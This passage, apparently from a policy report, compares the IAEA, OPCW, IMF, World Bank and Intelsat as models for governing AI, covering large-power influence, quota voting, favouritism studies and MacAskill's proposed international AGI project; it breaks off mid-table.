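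We can't be sure which motive mattered most to Washington, and some of the governments that voted with it may have thought Bustani a poor manager. Whatever the motive, later directors could all see that a large contributor could get a director removed within a few months, and that a court would only compensate him afterwards.

The United States failed, however, to block a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian head of the IAEA. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to his calls with Iranian diplomats in search of material against him. Too few other governments supported the effort to block him, so the United States gave up, and the Board reappointed him by consensus in June 2005.

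The United States preferred his successor, Yukiya Amano. A 2009 US diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, described him as firmly on Washington's side on the main strategic questions, including Iran. The cable is good evidence that he sympathized with the United States, but not that he altered any inspector's findings. It does suggest that influencing an appointment is easier than forcing a dismissal and leaves much less to challenge in court.

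### Depending on other countries' intelligence

Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they need to know where to look. In 1993 American satellite photographs helped convince the IAEA's Board that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites. Without such intelligence the agency would miss more violations, but the government that supplies it can choose what to share and when, and may have forged or misread some of it.

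Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Britain said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. American officials gave the IAEA copies of letters about a supposed uranium sale by Niger. IAEA staff checked the names and dates and found, among other errors, the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. He also said that the aluminium tubes the US government took for centrifuge parts were probably not for centrifuges, and that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

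This is the strongest evidence against the view that the agency simply serves the United States, its largest funder. The agency publicly contradicted the United States on a question of war. The invasion still began less than two weeks later, and searches afterwards proved the agency right.

ElBaradei's inspectors found documents about Iran harder to check. From 2005 the United States showed them papers, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work on a warhead. Iran called them forgeries, and the agency could not always show it copies because the governments that had supplied them objected. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran and shared parts of it. Inspectors could test these leads physically. From 2019 they took samples at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found traces of processed uranium at several of them, which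 gave the agency evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel.

### Iran and the agency, 2025–2026

Because of those traces and Iran's failure to explain them, the Board passed a resolution on 12 June 2025 that found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Nineteen governors voted for it, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and eleven abstained. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* treats the 2025 resolution as the forerunner of the 2026 vote.

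Iranian officials accused the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack, and claimed that stolen Israeli documents showed him working with Israel. Grossi replied that the decision to go to war was political and had nothing to do with his reports. Within days after the first strikes, he also told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, which undercut part of the case for the war.

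Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It has since let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. It has also not accounted for its stock of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA put at about 440 kilograms just before the war. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force later that month. In November the *U.S. Statement* (2025) urged the Board to give Grossi a clear mandate to verify and report under the restored UN resolutions. The Board passed a resolution demanding information from Iran, which then declared the Cairo agreement over.

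The dispute spread to the NPT review conference in May 2026, where the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Iran objected to this sentence and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. In June, Grossi told the Board that he supported the negotiations and was ready to verify an eventual agreement, according to the IAEA (2026). Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the Board again demanded access but did not send the case to the Security Council.

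It took that step on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expects little to follow, because Russia and China can veto any Council action and have said the referral had no legal basis. Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and blamed the American and Israeli strikes. Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. Iran's state-run PressTV was harsher. Its *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026) accused Western powers of using the agency to pressure Iran, and its *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026) reported that Tehran held the United States and Israel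 responsible for the standoff.

The votes weaken the charge of capture, because they don't fit a purely Western decision. Russia and China, which did not vote in favour, hold designated seats, so at most 11 of the 23 votes in favour came from designated members and at least 12 came from elected ones. European countries have only seven of the elected seats, so at least five governments from Latin America, Africa, Asia or the Pacific must have voted to report Iran. Some may have done so under pressure, but Iran had also plainly kept inspectors away from material they had a duty to check.

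Iran has a better case on unequal treatment. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. South Korea's cooperation and the very small quantity explain some of the difference in treatment, but its alliance with the United States probably helped too. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a proposed General Conference resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. Diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency if members adopted it. If that is right, the agency's biggest contributor used its money to protect itself and an ally from criticism, though the agency's findings about Iran remained sound.

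### An IAEA for AI

Nuclear inspectors mostly weigh, sample and seal material, then compare the results with a government's accounts. They can learn secrets while doing this, and in the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge plants worked out rules that let inspectors enter the enrichment halls at short notice without seeing sensitive parts of the design. But an inspector who memorised a centrifuge's design would still be years away from a working plant, while an AI inspector with the model weights would have the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The code and training methods could be nearly as valuable to a rival developer or an army.

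Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might allow a closer look at large training runs without exposing a state's secrets. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure a nuclear warhead component behind a barrier and show only a green or red light for pass or fail, but they never put it into regular use. A similar device in a data centre could show that a group of chips had exceeded an agreed limit without copying the model. The host would still want to know who had built the device, because American intelligence hid its equipment in this sort of monitoring system in Iraq. To address this, both sides could build the devices together, and the host could pick some at random and take them apart.

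When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Congress seems unlikely to give inspectors more access to the weights of a frontier model. China would probably insist on the same exceptions, and inspectors would then have the least access in the two countries they most needed to inspect.

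UNMOVIC's remedy of employing inspectors directly would help less in AI, because most people who understand frontier training work for a few American and Chinese companies, and many would expect to go back to them. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or reveal industrial secrets, and states can reject individual inspectors. Iran used that right in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI body could limit what any one person sees and require a long break before an inspector joins a developer, but both rules would make it harder to recruit good people.

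Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy argues in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible, because advanced work may be secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems. This is a strong objection to a general ban on AI, but a weaker one to limits on the largest training runs, which for now need big data centres. Ho and colleagues note that states negotiated verification for chemical weapons, with difficulty, but failed to do so for biological ones. States could succeed or fail with AI, because large clusters of chips are easy to find but copied weights are not.

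An AI treaty could easily reproduce the NPT's two classes of state by accident. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and a treaty that let existing frontier developers continue and barred everyone else would draw the same kind of line. Reserving seats on the governing board for the countries "most advanced" in AI would also favour the early leaders, and the IAEA's experience suggests that later members would struggle to change those seats. Drafters could instead apply one limit to every data centre in the world. Inspectors would then spend most of their time in the United States and China, whereas the NPT exempts the most powerful states from compulsory inspection.

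The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers will sometimes accept equal duties. It requires every member to destroy its stocks, and OPCW inspectors confirmed that Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia, suggests that Russia had not declared everything. Both countries had also come to see chemical weapons as having little military use, and they do not see frontier AI that way.

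If the OPCW had required two-thirds of all its members to dismiss a director, rather than two-thirds of the votes cast, Bustani's opponents would have needed 97 votes, but they had only 48. An AI body could adopt that rule as a simpler precaution and have a tribunal hear the case before the dismissal took effect. It would also need a way to suspend a director who was abusing the post, because such a director could do a lot of damage while members gathered enough votes.

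It would be harder to promise governments that accepting inspectors would not make them less safe. Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 both had inspectors in the country shortly before a bombing campaign, and inspections stopped or shrank afterwards. The inspections may not have caused either attack, and both governments had obstructed them. Still, a government that declares its data centres gives other states a list of targets, and it will want to know what those states would do if inspectors reported a violation.

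## The IMF and World Bank: how much influence large shareholders have

The United States had only one vote on José Bustani's dismissal, but the organisation depended on its money. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, countries that contribute more money also get more votes. The IMF lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies, while the World Bank finances development projects. Both provide something governments badly want, as an AI body would if it allocated computing power. They have done so long enough for economists to test whether governments friendly with the largest shareholder get more.

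### How members get their votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, the sum it must pay in. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the IMF creates. SDRs are a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up only 5.5 per cent of the total, down from 11.3 per cent at the founding, so they help small countries very little. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) gives the example of Namibia, which has 0.04 per cent of quotas and 0.07 per cent of votes.

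The IMF approves loans and makes most policy decisions by simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Some decisions need 70 per cent of the votes, and the most important, such as changing quotas or amending the founding treaty, need 85 per cent. The United States has 16.5 per cent, so the other 190 members cannot reach 85 per cent without it. No other country can block these decisions alone, but the euro area and Britain could if they voted together.

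The United States had 16.05 per cent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, according to the Bank's *United States* page. That is just enough to block changes to the arm's founding treaty, which need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States had 9.56 per cent at the arm that lends to the poorest countries.

A veto only lets a country block proposals. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the United States has much more voting power at the IMF than its share of the votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85 per cent, a few medium-sized members can also block a proposal together, which brings their power closer to that of the United States. The 85 per cent rule therefore makes change difficult for everyone, which benefits the countries that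 the original shares favoured.

### Quota reform in 2026

The IMF has a formula for working out what each member's quota ought to be:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much its foreign income and capital flows swing from year to year. The exponent narrows the gap between large and small members, and the IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

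The quota formula is less neutral than it looks. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the original, recalled that his superior had told him roughly what results it should produce. The present version, from 2008, only guides negotiations, and actual quotas now differ greatly from the ones it produces. Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if members applied the formula in full, or instead doubled basic votes to 11 per cent.

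| Share of IMF votes (per cent) | Now | Formula applied in full | Basic votes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.50 | 13.99 | 15.57 |
| China | 6.08 | 13.84 | 5.75 |
| India | about 2.6 | about 3.5 | about 2.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.64 | 3.88 | 5.74 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.41 | 7.03 | 8.90 |

The figures for India follow from its quota share of 2.75 per cent, as listed by Intelpoint, and from its shortfall under the formula.

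China has slightly fewer votes than Japan, although its share of world output, adjusted for local prices, is about five times as large. Applying the formula would correct this, but it would require American consent and would end the American veto. The Brazilian economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, a former IMF board member, said that "veto power is used to protect veto power" (quoted by Colodenco and colleagues).

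The formula also divides the Global South, because China and India would gain from it while sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would lose. African governments would do better with more basic votes, and 134 developing countries have asked to restore them to 11 per cent of the total, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). That change would leave the American veto intact and reduce China's share, so African governments and China can both complain about American dominance and still want incompatible reforms.

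In October 2023, IMF members failed to agree on a US-backed plan to raise more money without giving China and other large emerging economies bigger shares (Arab News, *IMF closes Morocco meetings without consensus on funding terms, conflict language*, 2023). Two months later they raised every quota by 50 per cent, which left their shares unchanged. But Sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat on the executive board, which now has 25 members.

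Even the 50 per cent increase has yet to take effect, because it needs the consent of the US Congress. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was still working to secure it, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Congress took five years to approve the previous reform, agreed in 2010. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026) reports that the next review of quotas cannot finish until Congress acts, and that the World Bank's review of shares ended without any realignment.

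Members did agree in April on a set of principles (IMF, 2026). Under these, future reviews should narrow the gaps between members' votes and their place in the world economy, protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" to any country's share at one time. More than doubling China's share would presumably count as excessive. In September the finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China and India, again called for reform (Reuters, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026). Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, say a main obstacle to reform is that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a larger role.

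The April principles also call for an open, merit-based choice of the IMF's managing director. Since 1945 a European has always held that post, and the United States has picked the World Bank's president. No voting rule requires this arrangement, which ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process* (2026) calls an unwritten "gentleman's agreement".

### What a temporary Security Council seat is worth

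The American veto does not cover ordinary loans, which pass by simple majority. Economists have tested whether the United States influences these loans anyway by studying which countries get them. Kilby (2011) lists more than a dozen studies that link IMF or World Bank lending to political ties, such as voting with the United States at the UN. Studies of UN votes are hard to interpret because a government that votes with the United States may also run the kind of economic policies that lenders like. A better test would use something that makes a country more useful to the United States without making it poorer or better run.

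Temporary seats on the UN Security Council provide what economists call a natural experiment, in which outside rules and events partly substitute for the random assignment used in a laboratory. Besides its five permanent members, the Council has ten that serve two-year terms, and five of those ten leave each year. Regional groups nominate candidates, the General Assembly elects them by a two-thirds vote, and no country may serve two terms in a row. A country therefore gains a valuable vote on a known date and loses it on another, whatever the state of its economy, and it cannot choose whether its term will coincide with a war.

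*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the American aid that developing countries received during their terms on the UN Security Council with what they received at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59 per cent on average when a country joined the Council, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent.

Aid to a country rose in the year it was elected to the Council, stayed up during its term and fell back almost as soon as it left. Kuziemko and Werker considered two innocent explanations, that a seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs or that a country might win both a seat and more aid because its standing in the world was rising. Neither attention nor standing would normally disappear that fast. The increase was also much larger in years when the Council had important business, which they identified partly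 by how often the Council appeared in the news. Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* puts the rise in the busiest years at 166 per cent.

The extra UN aid is more relevant to capture than the extra American aid, because the United States may spend its own money as it likes. The UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, which Americans had led since it was founded. Kuziemko and Werker conclude that the United States was using an international agency to reward Security Council members. If so, children in countries without a vote the United States needed may have gone without help.

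In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied the World Bank using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more new projects, even after allowing for economic and political differences between countries, but not larger loans. Their companion paper on the IMF, covering 1951 to 2004, found that Council members were also more likely to be in an IMF lending programme. Their later study of some 300 IMF loans between 1992 and 2008 found that Council members faced about 30 per cent fewer conditions, which could include abolishing a fuel subsidy.

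The main objection to these studies is that countries do not win Council seats at random. Dreher, Gould and colleagues (2012), in *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council*, found that elections reflect a compromise between populous countries' wish to serve often and a custom of taking turns. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states which give more aid are also more likely to win. Such differences would bias a simple comparison of members with non-members. They bias a comparison of the same country before, during and after its term less, especially since the ban on immediate re-election fixes the date it leaves.

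Temporary members of the Security Council may be worth bribing even though, by one measure, they have very little voting power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill, who used an index similar to Banzhaf's and gave each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the Council's voting power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. But a resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more. The United States may also pay for a larger majority because it makes a war or sanctions look more legitimate. It has also punished members for their votes, as when it cut aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990.

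These studies measure money better than they measure votes. Some Council members would have sided with the United States anyway, so the money may have rewarded their votes rather than changed them. Much of the follow-up work comes from a small group of researchers who often publish together, so the papers are less independent than their number suggests. Even so, the pattern appears in several kinds of aid and lending, and no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well.

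Favouritism may not always harm the projects. *The Costs of Favoritism* found that, by the World Bank's own ratings, projects approved for Council members did no worse on average, but did do worse when the borrowing country had a lot of short-term debt.

### Stone's account of informal control

*Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, offers an explanation of why the United States bothers with voting rules when it can steer loans without a veto over them. Stone argues that an international organisation runs on two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. On ordinary business, the leading state follows the formal rules and lets other members have their say. When its vital interests are at stake, it overrides the formal rules through informal channels, such as a call from the US Treasury to the IMF's management.

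Weaker members tolerate the leading state's interventions because it could otherwise act alone or leave, and the organisation would be worth less without it. In return, they get more influence over ordinary decisions than their power alone would give them. The leading state also has a reason to hold back. If it intervened routinely, other members would stop trusting the organisation, and a loan programme approved by the IMF would be no more credible than one written by the US government.

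Mexico's crisis of 1995 fits the account well. When Congress would not fund a rescue, the Clinton administration turned to the IMF, which committed $17.8 billion, by far its largest loan until then. European directors had very little time to consider the loan, and several abstained in protest, but it still went through. In an earlier book on the former communist countries, Stone had found that governments receiving more American aid spent less time cut off from IMF money after missing their targets.

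Informal influence is easier to exercise because the staff negotiate a loan before the board sees it. The board usually decides by consensus (Bretton Woods Project, 2020, *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance*), so there is often no recorded vote showing who pushed for what.

Stone's theory can fit any result if researchers assume the stakes were high whenever they find American interference and low whenever they don't. Testing it requires a separate measure of the stakes. The Council studies partly provide one, since nobody at the IMF or UNICEF decides whether a war will break out during Jordan's or Ghana's term. Payments were larger in the Council's busiest years, as Stone would predict.

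### The Doing Business affair

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report on how easily firms could register, borrow, pay taxes and so on. Governments cared about its rankings, and some reorganised their ministries to climb them. In 2020 staff reported that someone had altered the data, and the Bank hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

WilmerHale's report, published in September 2021, concerned two editions. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th to 85th place. Chinese officials had complained about earlier rankings, and the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was negotiating. According to the investigators, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed staff to find a way to improve China's ranking, as did Kristalina Georgieva, then chief executive, and her adviser Simeon Djankov. Staff changed China's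 data on starting a business, credit and taxes, which returned it to 78th place.

The changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition moved it up only from 63rd to 62nd, but they also let it replace Jordan as the most improved country. The investigators attributed the changes to pressure from Djankov. Staff told them that he wanted to reward a country that was important to the Bank, partly because it paid for the Bank's advice.

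Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her own role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said she had never pressured him and that the investigators had left out much of what he told them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the affair a coup attempt against Georgieva. The IMF's board questioned both sides and decided in October 2021 that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" improper conduct, so she kept her job. The Bank had already abandoned *Doing Business* because of irregularities in its data and questions about its staff's conduct.

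The dispute was mainly about who had ordered the changes. The Bank itself had found irregularities in the data and published corrected rankings in December 2020. China had less than 5 per cent of the votes at the time. On WilmerHale's account, it did not need a veto or even a direct instruction, because managers wanted its money and could guess what would please it. Stone's theory is about the most powerful state overriding the rules in an emergency. Here officials bent the rules for two smaller shareholders during fairly routine business, which suggests that an organisation's need for money can matter more than the distribution of votes.

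### A body that allocates computing power

An AI body might receive chips from its richer members and let universities, hospitals and companies elsewhere apply for time on them. The lending studies suggest that favouritism would be hard to see in any single decision. World Bank borrowers on the UN Security Council got more projects, but of normal size, and IMF borrowers on the Council got loans with fewer conditions. Similarly, a favoured country might get more applications approved or face lighter security checks, while every grant stayed within the published limits. Favouritism would probably increase when a donor needed the country's support elsewhere, such as in a vote on sanctions.

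If the body published every application, with the staff's recommendation, the conditions and the final decision, anyone could look for such a pattern, and economists could repeat Kuziemko and Werker's test. If more applicants qualified than there were chips for, choosing among them by lottery would leave officials with fewer approvals to trade for favours.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report illustrates a risk that an AI body could also face if it rated countries. The body might assess whether a country's laboratories were safe enough to receive powerful models while asking the same country to pay for a data centre. Its staff would know which rating would help secure the money, even if nobody told them. To limit this pressure, the body could keep its fundraisers away from its evaluators and preserve dated drafts of each rating so that auditors could see who had changed what.

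If votes depended on the chips each member contributed, the United States would start with a very large share. If changing the shares required 85 per cent of the votes, it might be able to keep that share long after its lead had gone. The founders could instead adopt a formula that recalculated votes every five years without anyone's approval. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, but other countries would at least know that before they joined.

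The comparison with lending is weaker in other ways. Governments repay IMF loans, and the IMF seldom has to turn one country down because it has lent to another. But an hour on a chip can serve only one user, so favouring one applicant would leave less for another. Applicants who lost out would have more reason to complain, if they could find out that another had been favoured.

An IMF loan also rarely threatens the countries that fund it, whereas computing power could help a rival develop weapons or train a competing model. The largest members might therefore care more about denying access than about rewarding friends, and the aid studies contain little evidence on denial beyond cases such as Yemen's. Stone's bargain would also be harder to sustain, since it depends on emergencies being rare. If American officials treated every large allocation as a security matter, they would constantly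 override the rules, and weaker members would have little reason to stay.

Countries that get computing power from an international AI body might find it easier to leave than IMF borrowers do. A government that has run out of dollars often has no other lender, but one that was refused computing power could try to buy it from a company or ask China for it. That possibility would restrain a dominant member somewhat. However, the chips have to be located in some country, and its government could cut off users it disliked without winning a vote.

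## Intelsat, and the proposal to build AGI on its model

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Only the United States had rockets to launch the satellites, so the other members depended on its equipment, much as the users of a shared data centre would depend on one country's equipment. An American company managed the system, and the United States had most of the votes at first but had given up its majority by 1973.

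William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, wants to use Intelsat as the model for an international project to build AGI. The project would have a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. He calls it an intergovernmental organisation in his draft treaty, but its decisions would bind members that voted against them, which would make it a supranational body.

### How the votes worked in 1964

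President Kennedy wanted a success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961. A global satellite network would give him one, and would also carry American television and telephone calls to countries that might otherwise turn to Moscow. His officials expected that if the government did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build its own network and serve only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how Congress responded in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company whose fifteen directors included three presidential appointees. Within a month, the government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it expected them to want one vote per country.

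Each member of Intelsat paid a share of the costs, called its quota, and its share of the votes equalled that quota. The negotiators based the quotas on how much they expected each country to use the satellites, judging by its international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the first American quota as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The annex must be right, because its 19 quotas add up to exactly 100 only with the higher figure. The lower figure also conflicts with the guaranteed American majority. Later members could take at most 17 per cent in total, and if they took all of it, each original quota would shrink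 to 83 per cent of its initial size. An American quota of 61.0 per cent would then fall to 50.6, close to the 50.5 that Forethought quotes, while one of 60.1 would fall to 49.9 and the United States would lose its majority.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. On the Banzhaf index, it had all the voting power over these decisions and the other 18 countries had none. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and COMSAT's fee. The threshold for these was the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant 73.5 per cent. The European members together had 30.5 per cent of the votes, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could block such a decision if they voted together.

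They could not always block it for long. On several matters needed to get the first satellites working, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together could supply exactly that, while Britain alone, with 8.4, fell just short. Intelsat's committee was supposed to seek unanimity and, according to Forethought, usually reached it. But members who know they will lose a vote have good reason to settle beforehand, so unanimous decisions are weak evidence that members had equal influence.

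COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose most of the contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. The other members therefore depended on COMSAT, the largest shareholder, for much of what they knew about the project. They did get the system they had paid for. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969.

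### Why the United States accepted a cap

The Europeans agreed to these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected European technology to have improved by then. But the temporary rules would stay in force until new ones replaced them. The new agreement needed approval from members with two-thirds of the quotas, so the United States, which had more than half, could have kept its majority by refusing to agree.

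American officials tried to keep most of the control over Intelsat. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a government paper, proposed that COMSAT should remain manager, at least for the time being, and that an annual assembly of members should be "generally of low key importance". Another official worried, in a memo in the National Archives, that an assembly where votes did not depend on how much each member used the system might decide against the largest users, particularly the United States.

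The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, went much further than either official wanted. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), no governor on the new board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much their country used the satellites. Any excess was split equally among the other governors. An important decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, regardless of their votes. The United States could no longer block a decision alone and needed three other governors to be sure of stopping one.

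Smaller countries also gained a good deal of influence. Five or more from the same region could share a governor even if they had invested almost nothing, though there could be at most five such governors. Every country also had one vote in the assembly, which decided on treaty amendments and had a say in appointing the director general. COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat in 1979.

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the 27 months of talks, explains why Washington and COMSAT gave way in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). He says that Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and COMSAT's managers could see that an organisation of that size would not remain an American one. They also expected other countries' use to grow faster than American use, so the American share would have fallen anyway. In return, COMSAT kept a management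 contract for another six years. Washburn was describing his own success, and he admits that COMSAT's chairman at the time seemed to take it as a personal defeat.

The United States also kept control of its rockets, which helps explain why it could accept losing votes. European governments wanted their own satellites but could not launch them until the Ariane rocket flew in 1979. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to COMSAT's president in early 1971, says that the United States would promise launches only for regional satellites that two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly had approved. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that the assembly would approve a satellite if the United States objected that it would seriously harm Intelsat. The State Department evidently expected the United States to keep winning votes in the assembly, where it had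 one vote out of about eighty.

The agreement did little to restrain the United States when it changed its mind. Intelsat's members could find that a rival system would damage the organisation, but their findings were only recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally. Washburn said the next year that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly all of them. Competition increased and the Cold War ended, and in 2001 the members' satellite system became a private company.

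### MacAskill's design

MacAskill set out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He calls his support for it tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to pursue the research. He mainly wants a good version of the plan to exist in case political opinion suddenly changes.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential suppliers to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes China will join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI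 or Google DeepMind, to build the AI.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits training runs to 10²⁷ calculations, which a country could exceed only with approval and under supervision. Non-members that kept to the limit would be "in good standing" and get a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that broke it would lose all trade in AI and its products.

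Shares would divide as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population
- 23 per cent for sale to countries, companies and individuals, in stages

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders to agree. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

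The arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's in 1964. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### What the shares would mean in practice

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone, as it could at Intelsat in the 1960s. MacAskill acknowledges this and considers it necessary to get the United States to join. But it is hard to decide which decisions count as ordinary. Neither of MacAskill's lists of major decisions includes the budget, which was one of Intelsat's fourteen important matters, or the choice of director or security staff. A US government that wanted more control could begin by appointing people it trusted to those posts.

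Major decisions, such as how a superintelligence should behave, would need two-thirds of the vote. The nine founders would together have 67 per cent, so if they all agreed, they could make these decisions over the objections of every other country.

A major decision would need the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so any four could block it. This rule would constrain the United States, but it is missing from the draft treaty in the plan's appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States would need another 14.7 points, which could come from any other members. If the other eight founders split their 15 points equally, each would have about 1.9, and four of them together would have 7.5, too few to block a decision. MacAskill may have left the rule out of the appendix by mistake. A government considering the plan should insist on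 having it in the treaty itself, where lawyers and courts would look for it.

Another problem is that company shares bring in money but carry no votes, and the plan does not explain how to count them. If they are left out of the total, every other member's share of the votes goes up, including the American share. If companies held 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale, 78 points would carry votes, and the 52 American points would be exactly two-thirds of them.

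It is also unclear whether the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. The plan allocates votes according to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of votes (per cent) | All shares vote | Companies hold 22 points, which drop out | The reserved 10 points drop out as well |
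|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.0 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
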